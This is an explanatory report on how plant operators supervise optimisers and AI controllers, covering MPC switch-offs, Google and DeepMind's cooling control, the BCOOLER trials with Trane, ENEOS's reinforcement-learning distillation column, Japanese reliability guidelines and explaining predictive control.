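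Shahab, Destro and Braatz (2025), in *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, advise plants to keep bright red and yellow for alarms. An optimiser that is working normally, or that an operator has deliberately switched off, should therefore appear in a neutral colour. ISA-101, the industry's standard on operator screens, calls for a written style guide, which is a good place to define how every screen in the plant will show "optimiser active", "at a limit" and "released".

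### How often operators switch MPC off, and whether they are right

Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* reports that advanced control was running 86% of the time on average in a survey cited by Shell, and 77% in a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon. A controller with 77% uptime is off for the equivalent of 84 days a year. The article adds that MPC and similar optimisers commonly deliver only half their original value within three years. Much better results seem possible, since Statoil, with about 90 applications, expected an MPC to run at least 99% of the time in normal operation. However, Strand gives this figure as a stage that each project reaches, not as a measured average.

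Operators can effectively disable an optimiser without reducing its uptime by leaving it on and narrowing its limits. Boder once investigated a large optimisation scheme on a refinery's catalytic cracker that the operators had switched off. He found that over time they had narrowed the limits on most flows, temperatures and pressures until the optimiser could adjust almost nothing. He calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers. On the tank, an operator who narrows the permitted range from 65–85 °C to 69–71 °C has in effect gone back to a fixed setpoint of 70 °C, yet the screen still shows the optimiser as active. The reductions multiply across variables, so halving the range of two leaves a quarter of the original operating region, and halving the range of ten leaves about a thousandth.

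One explanation is that operators distrust a controller even when it works well. Forbes and colleagues give an example from a paper machine, where two steam pressures control the moisture of the paper at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and the second steam pressure reaches its limit. Two separate PID loops would bring the first moisture back to target and leave the second one off. MPC lets the first moisture go slightly below target, which brings the second closer to its target. To an operator used to single loops, this looks like an overreaction. Forbes and colleagues say such an operator may turn MPC off whenever its moves make no sense to them, possibly for the rest of the shift. Other operators leave everything to MPC and blame it for every problem.

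Boder has seen some operators switch advanced control off simply because they like running the unit themselves. Others switched it off because they had missed the training, a decision he considers legitimate. Control Engineering's *Advanced process control in electric utilities* warns that one or two failures are enough to make operators never turn MPC on again.

The other explanation is that the controller is bad and the operators have noticed. Most of Boder's list supports this one. The controller may lack a limit that the operators care about, or its model may have been wrong from the start. The plant may now run at a different feed rate from the one the engineers tested. The optimiser may be pushing towards the wrong limits because someone set up its economics incorrectly. According to AIChE's advice on keeping control simple, when operators clamp limits to prevent poor control, the usual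 cause is a fault in the design or the model. Faulty instruments can also lead a plant to turn off part or all of an application, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications*. In a Japanese survey that Forbes and colleagues cite, 33% of MPC users named responding to deteriorating performance as a major problem.

Neither uptime figure shows what share of switch-offs were mistakes. But the people who describe the problem are mostly control engineers, who might be expected to blame the operators, and they put much of the blame on the controllers. That makes their account more convincing than it would be coming from operators. It also suggests that a plant should treat a switched-off optimiser as a fault report until someone has checked the model. More training is the right answer for the paper machine, but where a controller's model is wrong, training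 would only teach operators to put up with it.

Plants differ in how much freedom they give operators. According to Boder, most let them change limits and drop variables that are not critical. A few lock many of the limits, so that operators can change only the essential ones or switch the whole controller off. Locking prevents operators from gradually clamping the controller. Those who object to what it is doing have to switch it off, which is visible and forces engineers to deal with the cause. But locking also prevents sensible changes, such as when an operator knows that a pump vibrates above a certain flow and wants to keep the optimiser below it. A plant could instead leave the limits open, ask operators for a reason whenever they narrow one, and have an engineer review the changes every week.

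## AI control of cooling plants at Google and in two commercial buildings

Google's data centres are the best-known case of an AI optimiser that first advised operators and later controlled the equipment directly. Google announced the advisory system in 2016 and direct control in 2018. DeepMind, its AI laboratory, then helped test a similar optimiser, BCOOLER, in two commercial buildings, and in 2022 published far more detail about it than companies usually give. The systems are several years old, but that detail is enough to work out what an operator must know to supervise an optimiser.

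### From advice to direct control

Google had been applying machine learning to its data centres since about 2014, according to DeepMind (2016). In July 2016 it announced a system that learned from the records of thousands of sensors (Google, 2016). One group of neural networks predicted how efficiently the site would use energy. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could reject recommendations likely to break a limit. Engineers tested the system on a live data centre by turning the recommendations on and off, and reported that cooling used 40% less energy with the recommendations on.

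The saving for the whole site was much smaller. Data centres measure efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy divided by the energy its computers use. Google reported a 15% reduction in overhead, the part of PUE above 1. At a site with a PUE of 1.20, for example, the computers use 100 units of energy and everything else uses 20. Cutting the 20 by 15% saves 3 units out of 120, or 2.5% of the site's energy.

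Operators checked these recommendations and carried them out themselves. They learned some better practices this way, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found checking and carrying out the recommendations too much work, and asked whether they could have the savings without it. The system that followed makes a decision every five minutes, so anyone entering its settings by hand would have to do so 96 times in an eight-hour shift.

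The 2018 system sends its settings straight to the plant, and Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms to keep it safe. Before an action reaches the equipment, the AI discards options it has little confidence in, and the AI and the local control system each check the chosen action against their own list of limits. While the AI is running, software monitors the plant for broken limits and maintains constant communication between the plant and the AI, which runs in the cloud. The other four mechanisms apply to leaving AI control. The plant switches automatically to a neutral state if the AI breaks a limit, the transfer is smooth (the bumpless transfer that MPC also needs), conventional rules are ready to take over, and a person's override takes priority over anything the AI does.

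Gamble and Gao reported that average savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% some months later, compared with the plants' performance before AI control. Google had restricted the AI's operating range, giving up some savings for safety, and intended to widen it later.

### The trials with Trane

Google and DeepMind ran the BCOOLER trials with Trane, which supplies building management systems. One site was a university, where a single plant cooled several buildings. The other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In both plants, chillers make cold water for the air conditioning, and cooling towers outside release the heat that the chillers remove. The conventional control was a set of rules, called the sequence of operations, that started and stopped the machines and chose their setpoints.

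BCOOLER and Trane's rules ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and similar demand for cooling, and found that BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so a plant with poorly tuned rules might save more. But BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and at high demand, when the machines run close to full capacity and there is little to optimise. Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, one of them from July to November 2021, so the results may overstate the savings for a building in a hot climate.

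Savings grew during the trials, as they had at Google. Gamble and Gao attribute the growth at Google to the increasing amount of training data. Luo and colleagues give the same explanation for BCOOLER, but add that they fixed software faults during the trials and that autumn weather left more room to optimise. They could not tell which of these factors mattered most.

The 9% and 13% savings are better evidence than Google's 30% because they were measured on alternating days, whereas Google's figure comes from a comparison with an earlier period. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that double-digit savings figures are not always comparable and may be of little use for predicting what another operator would save.

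### How BCOOLER chose its settings

Every five minutes, BCOOLER received 50 measurements from the plant and had about a minute to return 12 settings. The settings included the water temperature for each chiller, between 40 and 52 °F (4 and 11 °C), the temperature of the water from the cooling towers, the flow and pressure of the pumps, and the number of machines running.

The settings had to satisfy 59 limits. Even a coarse grid of values would have given about 10 million combinations, but the limits reduced the number to roughly 100,000. BCOOLER tried more values close to the current settings than far from them, so that it could make fine adjustments and still consider a few large ones.

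Another 24 limits applied to measurements that BCOOLER had to predict, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant. It used ten neural networks with the same structure but different random starting values. For each combination, the networks predicted energy use and the highest or lowest value of each of these measurements over the next 15 minutes. Their predictions tend to agree where training data is plentiful and diverge where it is thin, so BCOOLER used their spread (the standard deviation) as its measure of uncertainty.

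BCOOLER added the spread to the predicted measurement and discarded the combination if the sum exceeded the limit. It then added the spread to the predicted energy use and picked the lowest total. Here are three invented candidates, with an upper limit of 45 °F on the water temperature:

| Candidate | Predicted peak temperature | With uncertainty added | Predicted power | Normal score | Score when exploring |
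|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.6 ± 0.5 °F | 45.1 °F, rejected | 480 ± 10 kW | None | None |
| B | 44.5 ± 0.2 °F | 44.7 °F | 500 ± 30 kW | 530 | 470 |
| C | 44.7 ± 0.2 °F | 44.9 °F | 510 ± 5 kW | 515 | 505 |

Candidate A would use the least power, and its predicted temperature is lower than C's, but BCOOLER rejects it because the networks' predictions for it differ too much. BCOOLER would normally choose C, even though B is predicted to use less power, because its predictions for C are more certain. An operator who saw only the predicted values would find both decisions odd.

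BCOOLER made 5% of its decisions as experiments, a practice called exploration. For these, it subtracted the spread of its predictions from the predicted power and picked an action at random, with lower scores more likely to be chosen. This favoured actions whose effects were less certain. With 288 five-minute decisions a day, the plant gets about 14 experiments a day, or about five per eight-hour shift. Each has to pass the same check against the limits as any other action, and the next decision can reverse it five minutes later. But an operator who doesn't know about exploration could spend an hour looking for the cause of a change in pump flow that was only an experiment. Labelling experiments on the screen would prevent this. It would also be sensible to let operators pause exploration, for example while a technician is working on a pump.

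The engineers wrote rules for how many chillers BCOOLER should run and left the other settings to its networks. They used rules because a chiller could not start or stop more than once every two hours, a limit that protected the machines, and a 15-minute forecast cannot show whether one chiller fewer will be enough for that long. An operator wondering why a third chiller has started therefore needs to look at the rules, even though the screen shows that the AI is in control.

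### Limits that nobody had written down

The limits were hard to specify. Facility managers could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every limit in advance or write the limits as formulas. The upper limit on one temperature depended on six other numbers, some of them live measurements. An operator could not check such a limit by reading a gauge, so a screen would need to show the limit's current value.

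Some limits conflicted, and at times BCOOLER found no permitted combination. The engineers found other mistakes by regularly comparing BCOOLER's actions with those of Trane's rule-based controller. Several times, BCOOLER's limits had prevented it from taking an action that Trane's controller took, so the engineers and Trane relaxed those limits. A few limits on measurements were so tight that both controllers broke them.

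Operators could use the same comparison. If the screen showed what the conventional rules would choose at that moment, operators could see how far the AI had departed from familiar practice and roughly what would happen if they switched it off.

### Testing a model before using it

The early networks' predictions barely changed when the engineers changed the settings, so the networks were useless for choosing settings. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal this fault, because Trane's rules had used many of the same settings throughout the historical data and the networks could predict energy use quite well from the weather and the demand alone.

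Luo and colleagues responded with what they call unit tests, a term from software engineering for small checks of one behaviour at a time. They took a real moment from the data, changed one setting, and compared the change in the prediction with what experts and past data suggested. At a demand of about 200 tons (700 kW) of cooling, for instance, two chillers use more energy than one, but at 800 tons they use less. A model that had learned the effect of a second chiller should get both cases right. The engineers collected a few dozen such relationships and combined the results into a single error score:

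score = average of |predicted change − expected change| ÷ typical size of the change

This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve it, the engineers cut the networks' input measurements from 176 to 50. They also trained only on data from when BCOOLER had been in control, even though they had about ten times as much from when Trane's rules had been in control. They sometimes accepted a worse ordinary accuracy score to improve this one.

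Tests like these matter more because the model is retrained daily, so a version that passed on Monday has been replaced by Friday. Operators can also follow the tests more easily than the network itself. An operator may not need to know about the network's 128-unit layers, but can say whether a second chiller should save energy on a mild evening, and could suggest new tests from experience.

### Leaving AI control and returning to it

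Trane's rules ran each plant by default. When BCOOLER was ready, it began sending settings, but the building's control system ignored them until an operator flipped a switch. After that, either the developers or Trane could turn BCOOLER off on their own whenever they were uncomfortable with what it was doing.

AI control also ended automatically in two situations. One was that BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount. The other was that it produced no settings, either because of a bug or because the limits ruled out every combination. The rules then took over, and Trane had to flip the switch by hand before BCOOLER could resume. (Luo and colleagues state this last requirement for manual exits, and it seems to apply to the automatic ones as well.)

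Manual re-entry wastes little energy and means that a person looks into the cause before the AI comes back. If BCOOLER drops out at 2 a.m. and nobody reviews it until 8 a.m., the plant loses six hours of savings. At a 10% saving, that is the energy the plant uses in 36 minutes. During the trials, the team sometimes discovered a faulty sensor or bad data because BCOOLER had dropped out. With automatic re-entry, the same faulty sensor could have made BCOOLER repeatedly take and lose control all night.

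A newer system leaves more of this to software. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser for hotel cooling that starts in shadow mode, calculating valve positions without applying them. After at least five hours, the software can promote itself to active control if it predicts a violation rate below 40%, and it demotes itself if the measured rate reaches 60%. It can send commands only to units that the hotel's register lists as live. A new model can replace the old one overnight, and restoring the old one requires copying a file. This would suit a building with hundreds of small units and no control room. But the optimiser was still in shadow mode on all 104 units when the paper described it in November 2026, so its automatic promotion had not yet been tested in practice.

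Luo and colleagues left out two hours of data after each handover, which is eight times as long as BCOOLER's forecast. BCOOLER's last decisions could therefore affect the plant well after the period its forecast covered. For example, if BCOOLER has just stopped a chiller, and the two-hour restriction also applies to the conventional rules, the plant may have to run without that chiller until the two hours are up. However, the analysts chose to leave out two hours to be safe, not because they had measured how long the effects lasted.

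Leaving those hours out also excludes any extra energy used in the handovers from the 9% and 13%. That energy hardly matters for a plant that switches once a month, but it could cancel much of the saving at one that drops out of AI control several times a day. Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026) add in *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*, based on two of their own projects, that restoring earlier software does not recover wasted energy or undo wear on the machines.

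During the trials, Trane's rules ran the plant every other day, so everyone knew that the fallback worked. In a permanent installation, nobody would know this after a year of AI control unless the plant had scheduled some days without the AI.

### What an operator has to know

BCOOLER once set a chiller to 47 °F (8.3 °C) when the upper limit on the water temperature was 45 °F (7.2 °C). The setting was correct, but an operator might reasonably have taken it for a violation and switched the AI off. The limit applied to a sensor on the main supply pipe, whereas the chiller followed its own sensor, which read 2 °F higher. When the chiller was set to 45 °F, the main sensor therefore read 43 °F. Warmer water takes less energy to make, so BCOOLER had learned from the data to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main sensor to exactly 45 °F.

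"Correct" here means correct according to the main sensor. BCOOLER had learned that the two sensors differed by 2 °F, but not which one was wrong. If the main sensor was wrong, the water really was too warm. The learned correction also works only while the fault lasts. If a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, a setting of 47 °F will then produce water at 47 °F, and BCOOLER may go on choosing that setting until it has retrained on new data. Operators should therefore watch the AI closely after a recalibration or switch it off for the day. Luo and colleagues did see sensor readings jump after a recalibration.

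To judge the 47 °F setting, an operator would have had to know which measurement the limit applied to. The rest of the case suggests six more things to know about any optimiser:

| What to know | For BCOOLER | What an operator might otherwise conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Lowest energy use for the whole chiller plant | The AI is wasting power in the cooling towers, when the chillers are saving more |
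| Variables controlled | 12 settings, with written rules for the number of chillers | The networks started the third chiller |
| Limits | 59 on settings and 24 on measurements, some of them changing with conditions | A 47 °F setting breaks a 45 °F limit |
| Forecast period | 15 minutes | The AI is preparing for this afternoon's heat |
| Exploration | 5% of decisions, about 14 a day | A strange setting must have a cause in the plant |
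| Retraining | Daily | The AI will respond as it did last week |
| Exit conditions | A serious violation, no available settings, or a person's decision; a person switches it back on | The AI will come back by itself |

The first row is based on what happened in practice. BCOOLER often set the cooling towers to produce colder water than Trane's rules did. The towers used more power, but the chillers then needed less, and total power use fell. An operator who judged each machine separately would see only that the towers were using more power. Similarly, Gamble and Gao say Google's operators were surprised when the AI used winter weather to make colder water than normal.

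Operators can learn the objective, the list of variables, the forecast period and the exit conditions once, in training, because these rarely change. The screen has to show what changes from day to day or minute to minute: the current value of each limit, whether the latest action was an experiment, and when the model was last retrained. It should also show the settings the plant is actually using. In these buildings the control system could modify BCOOLER's action before passing it to the equipment, so a display of the AI's request could mislead an operator much as the valve light did at Three Mile Island.

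None of this requires operators to understand neural networks, but it does require more of them than a PID loop does. For a small building with one part-time engineer, a 10% saving may not justify the effort. Zech and colleagues consider the operator's trust decisive because operators disable a system they do not trust, and a disabled system saves nothing, however well it performed in tests.

### Where such systems stand in 2025 and 2026

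A few very large companies now regularly use AI to control cooling. *The intelligent loop* (Talib, 2025) lists live systems at Google and Meta, pilots at Microsoft and a reinforcement learning system at Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre that cut costs by 11% to 15%. It gives Google's saving as up to 30%, the same figure as in 2018, so this is probably not a new measurement. The data-centre company Equinix also uses reinforcement learning to make small changes in airflow within safe ranges (Benitez, 2026, *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*). Jim Gao, who co-wrote Google's 2018 announcement, now runs Phaidra, which sells AI control for cooling.

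Progress elsewhere has been slow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Trane trials as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. In *The Smart Buildings Challenge*, Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues (2026), who include Google engineers, say that wide adoption of optimised building control "remains elusive", mainly because a controller made for one building does not work well in another. BCOOLER fits this explanation, since each site needed its own list of limits, its own data cleaning and long discussions with its operators.

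Most data-centre operators would not currently allow an AI to do what Google's does. In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked operators which decisions they would leave to a properly trained AI. Only 31% would let it choose equipment settings such as cooling setpoints, even within fixed ranges, down from 35% a year earlier, while 71% would trust it to analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms. The question did not specify a type of AI, and Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues suggest that operators are judging from reports about consumer chatbots rather than firsthand experience with specialist tools. The 31% is therefore weak evidence of how operators would judge an optimiser they had worked with.

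Some of their objections do apply to optimisers. Smolaks (2025), in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, reports that operators worry about losing control, not seeing how the software decides, and not building up their own skills. He expects them to prefer advisory systems in the short term, even though these save less. Google also started with an advisory system, and its operators asked to move on from it. Following advice every five minutes is tiring, so operators may stop following it if a plant stays in advisory mode for long.

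Data quality is another worry, and survey results on it conflict. Three in four vendors told Uptime Institute (2026) that at least some customers hesitate to deploy AI because they doubt their data. Yet on average more than 90% of the operators in Donnellan and colleagues' survey were very or mostly confident in theirs. The Trane trials give some support to these doubts. Engineers there found missing data, sensors stuck on one value and physically impossible readings in plants that had been running normally under conventional control. A plant controlled by simple rules can run for years with a sensor that is 2 °F off without anyone noticing.

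Vendors mostly respond to the fear of losing control by offering better fallbacks. Vigilent, which has sold machine learning for cooling since 2008, told Smolaks that its product had never caused an outage, because the plant switches to full cooling if the AI has a problem. Full cooling wastes energy but protects the servers, and nobody has to choose a setpoint. This works because more cooling is clearly the safe direction in a data centre. A chemical process often has no safe direction, since too cold can be as harmful as too hot, so its fallback has to be a working controller.

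Operators have little evidence for checking claims like Vigilent's. Donnellan and colleagues say that few organisations have experience with AI designed for data centres, and that those that do are reluctant to publish their results for fear of helping competitors.

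## Reinforcement learning on a distillation column at ENEOS Materials

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a reinforcement learning system has controlled two valves on a distillation column since early 2022. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022, and makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators had been working the two valves by hand, so there were no conventional rules ready to take over from the AI, as there were in the cooling plants at Google and in the two commercial buildings.

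### Two valves that people adjusted every 15 minutes

The column separates butadiene from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points, so small changes in heating can affect the purity of the product. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article by a vice president of the control supplier Yokogawa, describes two sources of heat. Waste heat from other processes is cheap but varies, and a boiler supplies the rest at extra cost. Rain and changes in air temperature also disturb the column.

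Operators used the two valves to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while recovering as much waste heat as possible. They adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which reports a talk by the ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura at a Yokogawa conference in 2026. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff say they had tried and failed to automate the valves with the DCS and with advanced process control, the family of methods that includes MPC. These accounts attribute the failures to disturbances such as the weather but don't describe the attempts, so a better MPC might also have worked.

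### The algorithm and its reward

Yokogawa developed the algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. Dynamic policy programming improves the control rule in small steps, with a penalty for any new rule that differs greatly from the last one. A kernel is a formula that measures how similar two plant conditions are, which lets the software estimate what an action will do in a new condition from what happened in similar ones. "Factorial" means that the software treats each valve's moves separately. If every valve has five possible moves, ten valves have nearly 10 million combinations but only 50 separate moves. Chemical Processing reports that FKDPP needs only about 30 learning trials.

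What the software learns depends on its reward. In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute calls the design of the reward the key to reinforcement learning. An invented reward for the column shows why operators should know about it:

reward = −(level error)² − w × steam

The level error is in percentage points and the steam in tonnes an hour, and engineers choose the weight w. Suppose one control rule holds the level exactly and uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour, while another lets the level drift by 3 points and uses 6 tonnes an hour. If w is 1, the rules score −10 and −15, so the software learns to hold the level. If w is 3, they score −30 and −27, so it learns to let the level drift. An operator who doesn't know the weight could easily mistake the drift for a fault. The real model keeps the level within about 5% of its target, and the staff would like to reduce that to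 about 2%.

### Six months of typing in the AI's settings

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's economy ministry. The team built a simulator from plant data and trained FKDPP on it, because trial and error on the real column could have spoiled product or caused more serious harm. The engineers then tested the model on a year of data from the real column, according to the Japanese government's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021), which uses the project as an example. Sakura says they trained the model further if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

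For the next six months the AI only gave advice. Operators reviewed the valve settings it proposed and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. Google's operators had found this kind of work too much trouble, but at Yokkaichi it replaced adjustments that people were already making. If the AI made a proposal every 15 minutes, the operators would have seen about 17,500 of them.

Classroom training can cover the AI's objective and limits, but it gives operators little practice at predicting what the AI will do. In the advisory stage, an operator can check the column, decide on the next move and then compare it with the AI's. If the AI proposes opening a valve that the operator would have left alone, the operator has time to look for a reason, such as a drop in the waste heat supply, and then watch how the column responds. After a few hundred comparisons, an operator should have a fair idea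 of how large the AI's moves usually are and what prompts them. Practising on the real column also matters because operators trained only on the simulator that the AI had learned from would pick up any errors in it, just as the AI would.

But operators never find out whether the proposals they reject would have worked. They are most likely to reject the strangest proposals, which are also the ones that most need testing. Rejecting a proposal can also cut short a longer sequence of moves. The column is sensitive to the weather, and six months covers only half the year. Some operators may also start typing in the numbers without thinking about them. A plant could check for this by recording how often they reject a proposal and why.

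### Thirty-five days and several phone calls

The AI controlled the valves directly from 17 January to 21 February 2022, when the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. Sakura says that in those 840 hours nobody took over manually and the column made no off-specification product. The AI had to stay within rule-based limits, and the plant kept its usual alarms and interlocks (automatic safety cut-offs). Direct control resumed after the shutdown. Yokogawa and ENEOS announced the AI's official adoption in March 2023, and Sakura says it has now run for more than four years without model-related problems.

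The operators were less relaxed during the trial than this suggests. One member of staff told Yokogawa that he received several calls from operators asking if it was OK to stop the AI. Even after six months of advice, they were nervous because the AI was using the valves in ways they had not thought of.

The trial's definition of success may have made it harder to stop the AI. According to Chemical Processing, the column had to run for at least 30 days entirely under AI control before the shutdown. Only 35 days were available, so stopping the AI after the fifth day would have left too little time for another attempt. The unbroken run is evidence of how well the AI worked, but it may also reflect people's reluctance to end the trial.

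Operators who phone for permission to stop the AI are also unsure of their authority. The operators at Yokkaichi seem to have doubted both their authority to intervene and when it was safe to do so, whereas those at Three Mile Island had the authority but did not know when it was safe. A plant can make operators' authority clear before a trial by telling them in writing to stop the AI first and phone afterwards, and by agreeing that a stop will not count as a failure.

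The staff say that operators now feel comfortable with the AI, and that people can learn from valve moves "humans would never think of". Some of those moves may well be better than an operator's, but a mistaken move can look just as unusual, and an operator who is comfortable with the AI is less likely to question it.

### Going back to an earlier model

The same staff were building a new model when Yokogawa interviewed them. If it didn't work, they said, "we can go right back to our current model. No problem." Such a rollback works only if the old model still suits the plant.

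A stored version has to include the model file, the list of measurements the model reads, their scales, the limits on its output and its target level. If technicians replace a level sensor that covered 0 to 2 metres with one that covers 0 to 4 metres, a reading of 50% means 2 metres instead of 1. An older model set up for the old scale would then hold the column at twice the intended level, even though its file is unchanged.

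Engineers should therefore record what has changed in the plant since they last tested each version. An invented record for a column might look like this:

| Version | In use | Plant changes since its last test | Can operators return to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January to March | Level sensor replaced in April | Only after a new test |
| B | April to September | None | Yes, approved in advance |
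| C | Since October | None | Current version, suspected of a fault |

Engineers could test version A again by correcting its settings for the new sensor, running it on recent data and then letting it give advice for a few days, as in the second stage at Yokkaichi. If version C starts controlling the column badly at 3 a.m. and only a manager can approve a change of model, the operators will have to work the valves by hand until morning. If the manager has approved version B in advance, the shift supervisor can load it at once.

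Accounts of the Yokkaichi model show why such a record is useful. Yokogawa (2023), announcing the model's adoption, says the same model could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. The later interview article says a new version, with even higher stability, began operating after the 2022 shutdown. Perhaps the old model would have worked and the engineers improved it anyway. But the two accounts leave it unclear which version produced the year of good results, and an operator would need to know that when choosing a version to return to.

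### Japan's guidelines on AI in plants

Three Japanese ministries have set out who should check an AI system in a plant and how. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) start with what the whole system must achieve. The plant turns this into requirements for the AI's output, and then into requirements for its data, development and maintenance. The butadiene column is one of the worked examples:

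| What the plant wants | What it requires of the AI |
|---|---|
| Equipment stays within its safe operating range | Propose only settings within that range |
| Output is stable under various conditions | Keep the accuracy of the proposed settings above a certain level |
| The column uses energy more efficiently than before | Propose settings that keep an energy-efficiency indicator above a certain level |

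How strict the safety requirements are depends partly on whether a person can catch the AI's mistakes. The worked example describes the advisory stage, when an operator judged every setting. Direct control removes that check, so a plant should repeat this part of the assessment before it makes the change. Another example, a system that grades pipe corrosion from photographs, includes a similar warning that the system's rating for human checking changes if engineers stop confirming the pipes it has passed as sound.

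The guidelines require tests before a reinforcement learning system goes into operation, even though such a system could in principle keep learning while running. Developers must also verify any simulator they use to generate data. The guidelines advise restricting the range of the AI's output, because pushing a plant to its limits can make it less stable. They also call for a new version of the model when equipment or operating procedures change. By the same logic, reverting to a model from before such a change needs as much checking as an update.

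Operators review the system's purpose, its development, the acceptance tests and later updates. But in the phase-by-phase list of duties, field managers and safety staff handle the design review, which covers the separate safety mechanisms. Including operators in that review would help, since they know best how hard the column is to run without the AI.

Yokkaichi was a rather favorable place to test these guidelines, because the heads of the project at Yokogawa and JSR knew each other from the committee that wrote them.

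### What stopping the AI would involve

The staff told Yokogawa that they could "simply stop the AI" if there was a problem and run the column from the DCS as they had before. For these two valves, that meant a person adjusting them every 15 minutes. Stopping the AI may take seconds, but operators then have to adjust the valves by hand until the AI is running again, and they may have to start in the middle of the disturbance that made someone stop it.

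In 2022 the operators had plenty of practice at running the column by hand. The AI has now done the job for more than four years, and anyone hired in that time may never have run the column manually for a full shift. Experiments have measured how people lose manual skills under automation, and Chemical Processing says that the results of manual control already varied with the operator's expertise. New operators have fewer chances to learn when the AI works well, and experienced staff are retiring, which the head of production technology at ENEOS gives as one of the industry's problems.

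Staff cuts could weaken the fallback further. The worked example in the government document lists a smaller round-the-clock workforce among the benefits of automating the column. If a plant does cut its workforce, there may be nobody free to work the valves when the AI stops.

Sakura recommends using AI on problems that conventional control has not solved, and keeping PID and advanced control where they work well. This makes sense for savings, but it puts AI on the equipment least likely to have an automatic fallback. A simpler controller that only held the level and wasted some heat might be good enough as a fallback for a few hours, though ENEOS's earlier failures suggest that even that could be difficult.

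Regular practice at manual control would use little extra steam. If four crews each ran the column by hand for one shift a month, that would be 4 shifts out of about 90. If the AI uses 60 units of steam where manual control uses 100, average use would rise from 60 to about 61.8, or 3%. Crews could also practise on the simulator, where they can try faults that nobody would want on the real column. The advisory mode is a partial fallback in which the AI keeps proposing settings and operators type them in. It would help if the connection to the valves had failed, but not if the model was wrong.

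### The evidence and later deployments

Almost everything known about the Yokkaichi system comes from Yokogawa and its customer, and Control Global produced its article with Yokogawa's support. Four years of routine use is still good evidence that the system works, because ENEOS would lose money if it didn't. The 35-day trial is weaker evidence than it first appears. Chemical Processing says that product quality during the trial equalled the quality in an average period of normal operation, so the column could evidently run well for weeks under manual control too.

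The 40% saving in steam is harder to judge. Yokogawa compares the AI with earlier manual control, which is a weaker test than the BCOOLER trials' comparison of alternate days. The figure also covers only the part of the plant's steam used to maintain the liquid level.

There is little independent research on this column. The survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) mentions a related algorithm applied to a process for making vinyl acetate. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* describes hard limits as a major remaining challenge for reinforcement learning in process control, which supports ENEOS's decision to keep separate limits and interlocks around the AI.

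Yokogawa has since used FKDPP on a larger process. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several coordinated FKDPP agents now control the removal of acid gases at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. The engineers again trained the agents on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity, and needed far less manual intervention. These figures also come from the supplier, and a detailed evaluation was still under way when it reported them.

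The technology is now a standard product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that a version of its CENTUM control system with built-in AI functions would go on sale on 19 November 2026. The AI runs as a block inside the plant's own controllers, and operators follow it from their usual screens like a PID loop, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026). This should make the AI easier to find and switch off, and it removes the need for a link to a separate computer. But an operator who knows PID can usually work out why a PID loop has moved a valve, and the AI block may be much harder to predict even though it looks just as familiar.

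## Explaining why a predictive controller acted

Model predictive control (MPC) can be hard to follow because it acts on forecasts as well as current readings. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a controller that starts cooling a greenhouse at 22 °C, although the upper limit is 25 °C. Strong sunlight is on the way, and the controller forecasts that without cooling the greenhouse will reach 28 °C three time steps later. A thermostat would have waited until the temperature passed 25 °C. An operator who sees only the current readings could easily mistake the early cooling for a fault.

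Tan and Hoffmann, who work for the automation supplier ABB, warn in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (2026) that plant operators switch software off the first time it gives a false output they can't explain. A good explanation could prevent needless switch-offs, but a persuasive one could also lead operators to leave a faulty controller running.

### Why ranking the current inputs misses the reason

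The best-known tools for explaining machine-learning models are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Both use the model's inputs and outputs without examining its internal workings. LIME makes many small changes to the inputs, records the outputs and fits a linear formula that approximates the model's behaviour near the current situation. The inputs with the largest coefficients matter most in that situation.

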